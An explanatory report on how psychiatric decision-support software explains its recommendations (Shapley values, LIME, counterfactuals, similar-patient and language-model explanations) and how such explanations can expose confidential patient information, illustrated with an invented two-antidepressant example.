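# Interpretability, transparency and patient privacy in psychiatric decision-support systems

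## What psychiatric decision-support systems do, and what explanation and confidentiality mean

A clinical decision-support system (CDSS) is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. In psychiatry, such systems rank antidepressants, estimate the risk of relapse or of a suicide attempt, or find the treatment guideline that fits a case. People who receive a recommendation often want the reason for it. That reason tends to depend on things the patient told a clinician in confidence, and an outside company may well run the software. How much of its reasoning a system should reveal, and to whom, therefore depends partly on the patient's right to confidentiality.

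### Why drug choice in depression is still trial and error

Depression affects about one adult in six at some point in life. Doctors have many antidepressants to choose from but can't tell in advance which one will help. They start with a drug that guidelines recommend, wait, and switch or add another if the patient does not improve. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, put the response rate under this practice at 42% to 53%. "Response" normally means that symptoms fall by at least half, so a patient can respond and still be unwell. Remission, where symptoms almost disappear, is rarer. Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Psychiatry in the age of AI*, cite 28% to 33% for the first drug in STAR*D, a large American trial of successive treatments. STAR*D's results need some care because its main publications departed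 from the trial's analysis plan. Xu, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring STAR*D*, report that earlier reanalyses found lower cumulative remission than those publications had.

A doctor also needs at least four weeks to judge whether each drug is working, according to Zhukovsky, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) in *A precision medicine trial of bupropion and sertraline for major depressive disorder*. *Real-World Antidepressant Prescribing Patterns and Comparative Safety Outcomes of Commonly Prescribed Antidepressants* cites a Danish register study that followed 113,175 people with depression for five years. Of these, 60.8% went on to a second treatment, 33.7% to a third and 17.1% to a fourth.

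No biological test yet shortens the search for an effective drug. Zhukovsky and colleagues tried to build one for two common drugs from brain scans, computer tasks and clinical measures. They then gave each patient a drug that either matched or did not match the patient's markers. Of the 26 patients whose drug matched, 61.5% responded, compared with 66.7% of the 21 whose drug did not. A trial that small could miss a modest benefit, but its results do not support using the markers to choose a drug. Patients with no favourable marker for either drug improved more slowly, but there were only seven of them, and knowing that a patient will probably do badly on both drugs does not help a prescriber choose between them.

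Machine learning has not closed the gap either. A review by He and colleagues found 19 studies that predicted outcomes for two or more drug treatments. Only one had a model that could rank treatments for an individual patient, and its accuracy was a modest 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the 19 used a formal explanation technique.

### What the software does

The simplest systems follow fixed rules. *Perinatal Identification, Referral, and Integrated Management for Improving Depression* describes depression tools that sort patients into bands by questionnaire score and recommend treatment for each band. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the example of software that compares a patient's diagnosis, symptoms, allergies and past treatments with practice guidelines. Newer systems learn their rules from the records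 of earlier patients.

PETRUSHKA, a web tool from a team centred on Oxford, is a good example of the newer sort. Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, describe how it reaches a ranking. One model, which the team trained on the English primary-care records of 187,757 people taking fluoxetine, predicts how severe a patient's symptoms would be after eight weeks on that drug. A second model draws on 130 randomised trials with about 40,000 participants and estimates how much better or worse each alternative would do for a patient like this one. The tool then adds the two:

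predicted outcome on drug X = predicted outcome on fluoxetine + effect of X relative to fluoxetine

Similar calculations give the chance that the patient will stop taking the drug and the chance of each side effect. The tool combines everything into a score between 0 and 1. In the first version, symptom relief, staying on the drug and side effects each carried a third of the weight, and patients said which side effects they would mind most. The doctor and patient then discuss the ranked list.

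A randomised trial gives the approach some support. In *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder*, Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues found that 17% of patients in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped their drug by eight weeks, compared with 27% in usual care. However, patients and doctors knew which group they were in, and a lot of data was missing. The trial also tested the tool as a whole, so we cannot tell whether seeing reasons contributed to the result.

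Suicide-risk systems instead output a probability and sometimes an alert. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, studied one in the neurology clinics of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. When a patient checked in, the model used diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographics to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the risk was 2% or higher, the software alerted the clinician with either a pop-up window or a quiet icon in the patient's summary panel. The pop-up led clinicians to decide on a risk assessment in 42% of encounters, compared with 4% for the icon. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* describes a larger system at the US Veterans Health Administration, whose model runs every month and identifies patients who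 enter the top 0.1% of risk at each of 141 facilities.

The Vanderbilt patients who triggered an alert had an average predicted risk of a little over 3%, so about 97 in 100 of them would be expected not to attempt suicide in the following month. The panel still displayed "elevated suicide risk score" for these patients, and the probability went into the electronic record. A CDSS therefore creates sensitive information as well as using it.

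Researchers have more recently begun testing general-purpose language models for the same work, but the evidence is limited. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* counted 14 studies of decision support, 13 of which used written case descriptions instead of patients. GPT-4 often picked suitable antidepressants, but in many evaluations it also included contraindicated or poor options. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and has replaced it several times since, so this finding may not apply to current systems.

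### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

People use "explainable" loosely. A survey of mental health papers from 2018 to early 2022 found 15 original studies that claimed to use explainable AI, and most of them named a technique without defining the term. Only three of the brain imaging studies checked their explanations against how a human might use them.

The authors of that survey proposed a framework, TIFU (Transparency and Interpretability For Understandability), that replaces explainability with something easier to pin down. A model is understandable, on this account, if it is both transparent and interpretable. Call the patient's data x, the features that the model computes from the data f(x), and the step that turns features into an output g. The model is transparent if x and f(x) correspond closely to how clinicians understand the same information, or if the relationships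 among them make clinical sense. It is interpretable if at least one of these holds:

- someone can state the calculation in g, so that the output makes sense as a transformation of the inputs;
- the parameters of g have a clinical meaning;
- the display lets a user explore how the output moves when the inputs change.

Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, meets every criterion in the framework. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s). Each weight can be interpreted directly. If "previous episode of depression" has a weight of 0.7, a previous episode roughly doubles the odds of the outcome, because e^0.7 is about 2. The millions of weights in a deep neural network can't be interpreted this way, so its designers will usually rely on the display criterion instead. That criterion is the framework's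 weak point, because a screen with sliders can give a doctor a sense of how a network behaves without showing why it behaves that way.

In its wider sense, transparency is how far a system's inputs, workings, training data, purpose and funding are open to inspection. Funding matters because a drug company could pay for a decision tree that is easy to read but leaves out its competitors' products. Interpretability is narrower, and means how far a person can follow the route from inputs to output. An explanation is the reason a person receives for one recommendation. Unlike interpretability, which is a property of a model, it is a piece of text or a chart about a patient, and staff can print, store or forward it. Some explanations come directly from the structure of a simple model, and others come from a second program that analyses a complex model afterwards.

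A model's predictions can be clearly explained and still be bad. TIFU treats validity and reliability as separate requirements.

### Why psychiatry may need it more

The case for treating psychiatry differently starts from the fact that its symptoms, diagnoses, causes and outcomes are related only by probability. Even if 80% of people with psychosis hold abnormal beliefs, a person with abnormal beliefs may still be unlikely to have psychosis. In a clinic with 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have psychosis, 40 of those 50 would hold abnormal beliefs. If 10% of the other 950 held them too, that would add 95 people, and only 40 of the 135 patients with abnormal beliefs, about 30%, would have psychosis. A doctor who sees "psychosis: likely" on a screen therefore needs to know whether this refers to the probability of psychosis given the symptoms or of the symptoms given psychosis, and what assumptions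 were made about patients without psychosis.

Doukas, Galanis and colleagues (2026), in *A Narrative Review of Ethical Issues in Precision Psychiatry*, add that psychiatry has no objective standard against which to check an opaque output. A radiologist who doubts a program's reading of a scan can wait for the biopsy, but a psychiatrist has little except the patient's own account. Doukas and colleagues conclude that psychiatrists should prefer an interpretable model whenever its performance is comparable to that of an opaque one.

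This argument is reasonable but limited. If the diagnoses in the training data are unreliable, an interpretable model will still reflect them. The word "comparable" also leaves open what to do when a less interpretable model predicts better, and Doukas and colleagues grant that deep learning often outperforms traditional methods. Interpretability does offer a chance to notice that the model has relied on something irrelevant or untrue of this patient.

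### Privacy, confidentiality and security

Privacy is a person's control over who learns what about them. A man who decides not to tell his doctor how much he drinks is exercising it. Medical confidentiality is the clinician's duty not to share what a patient disclosed in care unless the patient consents or there is another lawful ground. If the man does tell his doctor about his drinking, she breaches confidentiality by mentioning it to his brother at a party. Data security is the protection of stored information against theft, loss and tampering. It fails if a burglar takes an unencrypted laptop from the clinic, even if no staff member disclosed anything.

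Keeping data secure does not by itself keep it confidential. A hospital breaches confidentiality if it sends patient records to a company with no right to see them, even over a perfectly encrypted connection. The company is a third party, meaning anyone other than the patient and the treating team, such as a software vendor, cloud host, auditor, insurer or relative. Much of the advice that Doukas and colleagues collect concerns encryption, added noise and secure storage. These measures are worth having, but encryption does not stop the software from displaying a fact to someone who should not learn it.

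### What a psychiatric record holds, and what disclosure costs

Most medical records contain some sensitive facts, but a psychiatric record consists largely of them because clinicians work mainly through conversation. It may include suicide attempts, drug and alcohol use, childhood abuse, violence at home, and what the patient said about relatives, such as a husband or mother, who never agreed to appear in it.

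The software uses the same material. PETRUSHKA's predictors include childhood maltreatment, past psychotherapy and the suicide item on a depression scale. The suicide-risk model in *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* uses psychiatric and substance-use diagnoses and any history of self-harm. Even a simple tool can expose such facts. In *Precision medicine for depression*, Mulsant, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a decision tree to help doctors decide whether to change a drug that has not worked after four weeks. One of the four characteristics it uses is whether the patient has post-traumatic stress disorder, so anyone who reads the full path through the tree may learn that diagnosis along with the advice.

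Disclosure can harm the patient. An employer may turn down an applicant, or an insurer may refuse cover; Doukas and colleagues report both concerns from the literature. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which they cite as a bar to such uses, covers genetic information and not, for example, a note about an overdose. In a custody dispute, one parent's lawyer may use the other's hospital admission as evidence of unfitness. The patient may also lose standing among colleagues, neighbours and family, and the stigma can extend to relatives. Some patients avoid care to prevent exposure. Others presumably come but say less, which leaves the doctor, and any model that learns from the record, with less complete information.

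It is much harder to say how often these things happen. Only eight of the 62 publications that Doukas and colleagues reviewed were original empirical studies, so their review is weak evidence of frequency, though it is good evidence of what worries people who write about the subject.

### Who receives an explanation

The treating clinician needs an explanation that lets her check the recommendation against the patient in front of her. It should include which facts the software used, which were missing and how it applied its logic to this case. The FDA recommends roughly that, along with a plain-language account of the data and methods behind the tool. The patient needs a shorter explanation, in ordinary words, of what the advice means for the choice at hand, with enough detail to spot a mistake in the record.

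An auditor checking whether a tool underestimates depression risk in older adults, for example, needs results across thousands of patients but not their names. A regulator wants to know what the product is for, what data it was trained on and whether it performs as its maker claims. The vendor's engineers want to know why the software failed on a certain input, which they can often work out from an artificial case.

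The explanation given to the clinician contains the most confidential detail, but showing it to her does the least harm because she already knows most of it. The risk of harm grows when a system produces only this explanation and sends it to everyone.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether explanations help and what private information they reveal. Philosophical and ethical arguments can establish what patients are owed if certain premises hold, but finding out how prescribers use explanations requires experiments and clinical trials, and many of the experiments use invented patients. Documented cases of commercial influence or leaked records show that these things have happened, but not how common they are. In privacy attacks, researchers try to recover facts about people from a model's outputs or explanations. A successful attack shows that a leak is possible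 under the researchers' conditions, which may be easier for an attacker than those in a real hospital. Surveys and interviews record what patients and clinicians say they want, though people do not always act on those preferences. Statutes and court rulings establish who has a duty to explain or to keep information confidential, but they don't show whether that duty is met in practice.

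## How a treatment recommendation is explained step by step

Before the software can recommend a drug to a doctor, people have to decide what it should predict, which patients it should learn from and how it should compare drugs. A full explanation would cover all of these decisions, but most explanation methods cover only the last calculation, in which the software turns facts about one patient into a score.

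### An invented example with two drugs

The following example and its numbers are fictional. A clinic's software chooses between two antidepressants, A and B, by predicting how likely the patient is to stop taking each one within eight weeks. It uses three inputs: the patient's score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27; whether the patient has attempted suicide (1 for yes, 0 for no); and how many units of alcohol the patient drinks a week. The average patient scores 16 and drinks 8 units. One in ten patients has attempted suicide, so the average for that input is 0.10.

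Each drug has its own linear model, which produces a score s, the log-odds of stopping. Logistic regression converts s into a probability.

Drug A: −1.0 + 0.05 × (PHQ-9 − 16) + 0.80 × (attempt − 0.10) + 0.03 × (units − 8)

Drug B: −0.8 + 0.05 × (PHQ-9 − 16) + 0.20 × (attempt − 0.10) + 0.01 × (units − 8)

For the average patient, every bracketed term is zero. This patient has a 27% chance of stopping drug A and a 31% chance of stopping drug B, so the software recommends A. The next example is a woman who scores 20, has attempted suicide once and drinks 28 units a week.

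| | Average | This patient | Drug A | Drug B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | | −1.00 | −0.80 | −0.20 |
| PHQ-9 | 16 | 20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Previous attempt | 0.10 | 1 | +0.72 | +0.18 | +0.54 |
| Alcohol | 8 | 28 | +0.60 | +0.20 | +0.40 |
| Total log-odds | | | 0.52 | −0.22 | 0.74 |
| Chance of stopping | | | 63% | 45% | |

The software recommends B for her, and the last column shows why. Her PHQ-9 score raises the log-odds by the same amount for both drugs, so it doesn't affect the choice. The attempt and the drinking count much more heavily against A than against B, and the explanation has to name both. "Two items in your record favour drug B" would be true, but the doctor couldn't check the items without knowing what they were.

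Explaining only the winning drug's score can mislead a doctor. All three inputs count against drug B, and the software chose it only because drug A scored worse. The PHQ-9 and the drinking tie for the largest contribution to B's score, at 0.20 each, so a doctor who saw only those numbers might conclude that the software chose B because the patient is severely depressed.

In their review of 19 studies, He and colleagues draw the same distinction in general terms. A prognostic feature, like the PHQ-9 here, predicts how a patient will do whichever drug they take, while a predictive feature affects which drug is better for them. Only predictive features can explain a choice between drugs. Most of the studies did not formally separate the two kinds.

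### From the question to the screen

The software estimates which of two drugs the patient is less likely to stop taking. This is a much narrower question than which treatment would help her most. The software can't recommend psychotherapy or a third drug, because neither was included as an option. An explanation should therefore state the question and the available options.

The doctor next needs to see each value in the patient's data, with its date, its source and whether the software filled a gap. The figure of 28 units may be what she told a nurse last week, or a guess from three years ago. Suppose the clinic had no record of her drinking and the software substituted the average. It would still recommend B, but only because of the suicide attempt, and the doctor would not know that the software had not taken her own drinking into account unless the screen marked the figure as a substitute.

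The weights come from earlier patients, so an explanation should describe who they were and how many took each drug. Drug A's weight for a previous attempt is 0.80 and drug B's is 0.20. If each has a standard error of 0.30, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to 1.4, so the difference, which is the main reason for choosing B, could be noise. He et al. raise this problem with studies that train a separate model for each drug. Some differences between drugs seem to be real. In one study they reviewed, models for escitalopram and nortriptyline each scored 0.77 on their own drug but 0.57 to 0.62 on the other, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But in another, a model trained on sertraline predicted response to escitalopram, a similar drug, better than chance.

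The explanation should also state which outcome the software predicts, because "better" can mean many things. Most studies in the review used the usual standard, a halving of symptoms, but one required only a 20% fall after two weeks. The largest, with 77,226 patients, measured whether people kept collecting their prescriptions for at least 90 days. The hypothetical software counts stopping an antidepressant as failure, whether people stop because it makes them ill, because it does nothing or because they feel well again.

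An explanation of the model itself should give its type, its weights if readable, and its test results, including calibration. Calibration is whether about 63 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 63% actually stop. He and colleagues found only one study that reported calibrated probabilities. This is a serious gap because a doctor who compares 63% with 45% relies on both numbers being accurate.

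The software then scores each drug and ranks them. The ranking doesn't show how close the scores were. The average patient's 27% and 31% produce a first and a second place, just as her 45% and 63% do. Real tools often combine several outcomes, as PETRUSHKA does with symptoms, side effects and staying on the drug. The weight on each outcome is a value judgement that the explanation should disclose. Any adjustment to a drug's baseline is also a value judgement to disclose, since a drug maker could use it to favour its own product without changing any patient-specific contribution.

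Finally, a designer decides what appears on the screen. It could be "Drug B", two percentages, or a bar chart with "previous suicide attempt" in large type. At this step, confidential facts that were only inputs to a calculation become readable to a relative in the room.

### Shapley values

The contributions in the table are an example of feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it pushed the output up or down. The best-known kind comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payout fairly among players who had earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied his solution to machine learning under the name SHAP. The inputs are the players, and the payout is the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction.

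With M inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only those inputs are known. This is equivalent to revealing the patient's facts one at a time, measuring how much the prediction changes when fact j is added, and averaging that change over all possible orders.

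The order in which facts are revealed matters because the predicted probability isn't linear in the inputs. To calculate the woman's chance of stopping drug A, the model uses the average for any fact not yet revealed. Revealing the suicide attempt first raises the chance from 27% to 43%, or 16 points, and revealing it last raises it from 45% to 63%, or 18 points. The formula gives these two cases a weight of one third each and the two cases where the attempt is revealed second a sixth each, which comes to 17 points for the attempt. The same calculation gives 14 points for the drinking and 5 for the PHQ-9, and the three add up to the 36 points between 27% and 63%.

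For a linear model with independent inputs, the formula becomes much simpler. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, give the proof. Write the model as β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ. If it knows only the inputs in S, its expected output uses the patient's own values for those inputs and the averages for the rest:

v(S) = β₀ + Σ (i in S) βᵢxᵢ + Σ (i not in S) βᵢE[xᵢ]

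Adding input j replaces βⱼE[xⱼ] with βⱼxⱼ, so the output changes by βⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]) whatever else is in S. The average of a constant is that constant, and therefore

φⱼ = βⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ])

Each drug's contributions in the table are Shapley values, calculated as the weight times the distance from the average. For example, the suicide attempt contributes 0.80 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.72 to drug A. Shapley values are also additive across models, so the value for "A minus B" is the value for A minus the value for B. The last column therefore gives a Shapley explanation of the choice between the two drugs on the log-odds scale.

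Aas and colleagues concede that few doctors think in log-odds. Percentages are easier to read, but contributions expressed in percentages no longer follow the simple rule. The PHQ-9 score then gets a contribution of 5 percentage points for drug A, even though it can't affect which drug is recommended.

Correlated inputs cause a deeper problem, because Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, fills in unknown inputs as if they were unrelated to the known ones. Aas and colleagues warn that this can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. When they instead filled in values that were likely given the known inputs, the explanations for a mortgage default model were completely different from those of the original method.

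For the invented patient, the approach that Aas and colleagues favour would give the PHQ-9 some credit for the choice of B, because people with high scores are probably more likely to have attempted suicide. Under Kernel SHAP's assumption, the PHQ-9 gets no credit, which is the better answer for a doctor who wants to know what the software used. However, Kernel SHAP tests the model on combinations of facts that hardly any real patient has.

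Shapley values also reveal information about the inputs they explain. In *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) reconstructed many private inputs by combining the values with queries to the model.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which approximates how a complex model behaves for one patient and similar patients. The program makes thousands of altered copies of the patient's record, for example with less drinking or no suicide attempt, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model with few variables to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the real patient. The coefficients of this simpler model are the explanation.

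Explaining individual predictions can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a program that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist with 94% accuracy. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism. A hospital could use the same method to catch a model that relied on patient ID numbers.

A LIME explanation is post hoc, meaning that a second program produces it after the prediction, and it can be unfaithful to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model's output curves sharply even among cases close to the patient's, there may be no faithful straight-line approximation. The explanation also depends on how "close" is defined. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that LIME is unstable for patients with few similar cases in the data. A heavy drinker with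 a past suicide attempt may well be such a patient.

LIME's numbers are also easy to misread. In some versions they are slopes, which show how steeply the prediction changes with an input rather than how much this patient's value added. Applied to drug A's log-odds, such a version would give a slope of 0.03 per unit of alcohol for every patient, whereas the Shapley value for alcohol would be +0.60 for the woman who drinks 28 units and −0.24 for a teetotaller.

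### Whether the same patient gets the same explanation twice

To compute an exact Shapley value, a program must consider every subset of the inputs. Three inputs have eight subsets, but 30 have more than a billion, so most software takes a random sample of them. LIME also creates its altered copies at random. Running either method again can therefore give a different explanation of the same prediction.

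Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how SHAP explanations vary between runs on income, credit and diabetes data. They found that explanations could be unstable even when the model's confidence in a prediction was high. In one example, a model rejected a loan applicant with high confidence. The first run of SHAP gave the top three factors as credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length. A second run on the same model and applicant gave three different ones, which were savings, checking account and credit history.

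Other results are more reassuring. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP perfectly stable on two datasets, one of them on diabetes. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) repeatedly explained 120 predictions from a fixed income model and found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP, though the two methods had unequal computing budgets. Replacing exact ages with age bands changed the SHAP value for age by more than random variation in all six versions of the test, but the ranking of the inputs hardly changed.

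The studies probably disagree about rankings because they varied different things; Hwang and colleagues drew a new comparison group of 100 people for each run. None of the studies used psychiatric records, so they can't show how often a psychiatric explanation would change, but they do give a clinic good reason to run the explanation several times before relying on it. Repeating one method also doesn't show whether another method would agree. On heart-disease data, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME ranked the top inputs differently from the SHAP methods.

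Explanations that change each time the system is run are a problem for confidentiality as well as accuracy. If Monday's printout attributes a recommendation to the patient's drinking and Tuesday's attributes the same recommendation to a past suicide attempt, anyone who reads both printouts learns two sensitive facts instead of one.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different about a patient for the recommendation to change. The usual method is to search for the smallest change to the patient's data that would produce a different recommendation.

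For the invented patient, no single change would switch the recommendation from Drug B to Drug A. The software would still recommend B if she had never attempted suicide but drank 28 units a week, or if she had attempted suicide but drank nothing. The correct counterfactual is "Drug A, if you had never attempted suicide and drank fewer than 21 units a week." This explanation is short and clear, and it discloses both her suicide attempt and her drinking, but it is useless as advice because she can't change her past.

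*Explainable Counterfactual Reasoning in Depression Medication Selection at Multi-Levels (Personalized and Population)* (Qin, Chignell and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to symptom scores from 1,468 participants in ten randomised trials, supplied by the drug company Eli Lilly. The researchers trained a model to predict either an SSRI, an antidepressant that acts mainly on serotonin, or an SNRI, which also acts on norepinephrine. For one patient whom the model assigned to an SSRI, adding two points to both the poor appetite score and the trouble falling asleep score changed the prediction to an SNRI. The researchers then generated ten counterfactuals for a patient and counted how often each symptom changed. "Suicidal thoughts or actions" was among the five most influential symptoms, so this kind of explanation can also display a sensitive answer prominently.

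Qin and colleagues say their results show how symptoms causally influence prescribing. The data can't support that, because chance decides who gets which drug in a randomised trial. However, the researchers counted lower doses of two SNRIs as SSRIs, so symptoms may have affected a patient's drug class by influencing the dose. The model might also have learned differences between the ten trials. A counterfactual describes how the model would behave if an input changed, which may be quite different from how the patient would respond.

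The same mistake is possible with any of these methods. Drug A's weight of 0.03 for alcohol means that heavier drinkers stopped A more often. It doesn't follow that this woman would stay on A if she drank less, since the drinking might go along with something else that makes people stop, such as unstable housing.

### Explanation by similar patients

A program can also explain a recommendation by pointing to earlier cases: "Of 40 patients like you who took drug A, 25 stopped; of 40 who took drug B, 18 did." This feels natural to doctors, who already reason from cases. *From Explainability to Action* (Kandala, Moharir and Nayak, 2025) describes a system called ProtoDep that explains a person's predicted depression risk by comparing their social media profile with representative examples.

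Patients who match on PHQ-9 score and age may differ in other ways that matter, and a different measure of similarity would select a different 40. The comparison between drugs may also be unfair. If doctors tended to give drug A to people for whom other drugs had already failed, more of them would stop taking it even if it were just as good. And unless the software made its prediction by looking up similar patients, the cases are illustrations chosen afterwards, which, like LIME explanations, can misrepresent how the model made its prediction.

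Case-based explanations may disclose facts about another patient, a privacy risk that the other methods mostly avoid. A description of "a 34-year-old teacher who stopped after an overdose" could identify her to a reader from the same town. Group totals are safer, provided the groups are large.

### Narratives written by a language model

Kandala and colleagues argue that a SHAP chart is little use to a psychiatrist with 15 minutes for a consultation. They propose giving a language model the attributions, clinical guidelines and the patient's history, and having it write a short account in clinical language. They describe a similar system for suicide risk. One model predicts risk from clinical notes, SHAP finds the main risk and protective factors, and a language model turns them into a summary that follows a standard suicide assessment. They did not test their own design, and they list invented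 content and unfaithfulness among its risks.

In the invented example, a language model given "previous attempt +0.54, alcohol +0.40" might write, "Drug B is safer for this patient because alcohol interacts with drug A." This is plausible and could be true, but the software's calculation doesn't consider drug interactions. The model might instead spare the patient's feelings by writing that drug B suits people with more severe depression, but that would be false.

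When a language model is asked to write out its reasoning before it answers, the written steps may still differ from whatever produced the answer, although Kandala and colleagues say this method makes the logical path "transparent by design". It is more reliable to check the finished text automatically against the attributions, or to use fixed sentences with blanks for the facts. Any error in the attributions also carries over into the narrative, which sounds more certain than a chart. If an outside company runs the language model, that company receives the patient's most sensitive facts in order of importance.

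### Models that need no separate explanation

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that its own structure serves as the explanation. The two-drug software qualifies, and it turns out to be even simpler than it looks. Subtracting one formula from the other leaves

A minus B = −0.42 + 0.60 × attempt + 0.02 × units

The software recommends B whenever this value is above zero, which happens if the patient has attempted suicide or drinks more than 21 units a week. Otherwise it recommends A. A doctor can check that rule in seconds and may well object to it. She can also see, without running SHAP, that the PHQ-9 does not affect the recommendation.

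The rule is a faithful explanation because it is the calculation itself, but it is simple enough to reveal private information. Anyone who knows it and sees "Drug B" on a prescription from this clinic can infer that the patient has attempted suicide or drinks heavily, even without seeing an explanation. Mentioning only the drinking to protect the patient's privacy would mislead the doctor. She would expect the recommendation to change if she corrected the alcohol figure, but it would stay the same because the suicide attempt is also enough by itself to produce B.

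Kelly, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Model With Probabilistic Integrated Scoring for Mental Health Treatment Prediction*, built a more realistic example. Their model helps to assign patients to one of four online therapy programmes, for depression, panic, social phobia or specific phobia. It copies the way clinicians already use questionnaires:

1. It multiplies each answer by a learned weight and adds up the results for each questionnaire. A total can't fall below zero.
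2. It gives each total a further weight for each programme and adds other facts, such as previous diagnoses, alcohol and drug use.
3. It converts the four results into probabilities that sum to 1.

A clinician can start from the recommendation "panic", see that the panic questionnaire contributed most, and then see which answers raised that score. The model also repeats each prediction many times with a few randomly chosen weights switched off. If the probabilities for two programmes overlap across the repeats, the display shows that both are credible. For one patient whom psychologists had assigned to panic treatment, panic had the highest probability, but its range overlapped with that for depression.

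The data came from a Danish national service between 2019 and 2022 and covered 91 inputs. The abstract lists 1,088 patients, but the methods section lists 1,068, which is the sum of the 801 used for training and the 267 used for testing. Balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers averaged across the four programmes, was 0.79 on the test patients, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

That figure measures agreement with the clinic's psychologists, because the model learned to predict which programme they chose. The psychologists had seen the same questionnaires as the model, plus free text and an interview that it did not have. Nobody checked whether patients did better in the programme the model recommended, so if the psychologists were systematically wrong, a model that copied them would still score well. Kelly and colleagues also say they have not yet shown that clinicians find the model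 interpretable in practice.

Retraining can change even this model's explanations. When the researchers trained it 30 times, the most important factor for depression was the PHQ-9 score in 21 runs and a previous diagnosis of depression in nine. The two inputs overlap, and the training method tends to keep one of a correlated pair and drop the other. Unlike a LIME explanation, each version's explanation is faithful to the model it comes from, but a patient could get a different reason after a software update. Some reasons are also sensitive, such as the use of euphoric drugs or pills, which was the strongest factor against recommending the panic programme.

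### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Many researchers assume that simple models predict less accurately than complex ones. Lundberg and Lee describe a "tension between accuracy and interpretability", and Kandala and colleagues write that simple models are not powerful enough for complex data. If they are right, requiring a readable model could lead to worse treatment for some patients.

Kelly and colleagues did not report how a less transparent model performed on the same patients, so their study can't show whether interpretability reduces accuracy. Qin and colleagues did make such a comparison, using 17 models. Their random forest, which combines many decision trees, was right 85% of the time, compared with 73% for logistic regression and 75% for a single decision tree. Taken at face value, choosing one of these two more interpretable models means a large loss of accuracy, 10 to 12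 percentage points.

There is good reason to doubt the gap, however. The SNRI group had only 347 patients, so the researchers blended data from real patients to create artificial ones, bringing the total to 1,121. The reported results include all 1,121, so about two thirds of the SNRI group was artificial. A random forest can do well on an artificial patient if it was trained on the real patients used to create it, while a linear model benefits much less. Greater complexity did not consistently help, either. Gradient boosting, which also combines many trees, scored 70%, lower than logistic regression.

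The wider evidence on antidepressants is similar. In work by He and colleagues, performance depended more on which inputs a study used than on the type of algorithm. On clinical data alone, methods that combine many models did not consistently beat simpler ones. The highest scores came from small studies that used brain recordings or similar data, without testing on outside data. In another study, the models averaged 70.1% balanced accuracy on the study's own data, but the only model tested on outside data scored 61.3%. These are mostly comparisons between studies with different patients and outcomes, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison of methods on the same data.

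For software that uses questionnaires and ordinary clinical records, the claim that interpretability reduces accuracy is unproven, and any loss is probably small. The claim is more plausible for brain scans, speech and free-text notes, where no short list of weights can capture the input. A developer who wants to use an opaque model for drug choice should test it against a simple one on the same new patients, and show that it improves enough recommendations to justify explanations that may not reflect how the model reached them.

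## Arguments about whether explanations are owed and whether they threaten confidentiality

The arguments that clinicians and patients are owed an explanation don't all require the same thing. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes explaining how a system works in general from explaining one result. It compares software with a laboratory test. Doctors know which chemical reactions the test depends on, but they can't explain why one sample gave the result it did. Software can often supply both explanations. This matters for confidentiality because a general description of the system need not mention any patient, while an explanation of one patient's result usually has to mention that patient.

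### The case for requiring explanations

The argument from informed consent is that a patient can agree to treatment only if she understands its nature and risks. If software shaped the recommendation, she needs to understand something about the software too, and her doctor can't describe a system that nobody has explained to him. Amann and colleagues think she needs to know the core principles and main risks, roughly as a patient does before an MRI scan. For software, that means knowing the program's inputs and outputs and how it learned from examples.

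This all concerns the system in general, so the consent argument doesn't establish a right to know why the software recommended drug B for her, though it does give her a claim to know what the tool is designed to achieve. Amann and colleagues describe a system built to maximise survival, which may serve a patient badly if she cares more about relief from suffering. Similarly, a patient who would accept any side effect to feel better should know that the first version of PETRUSHKA gave side effects a third of the weight.

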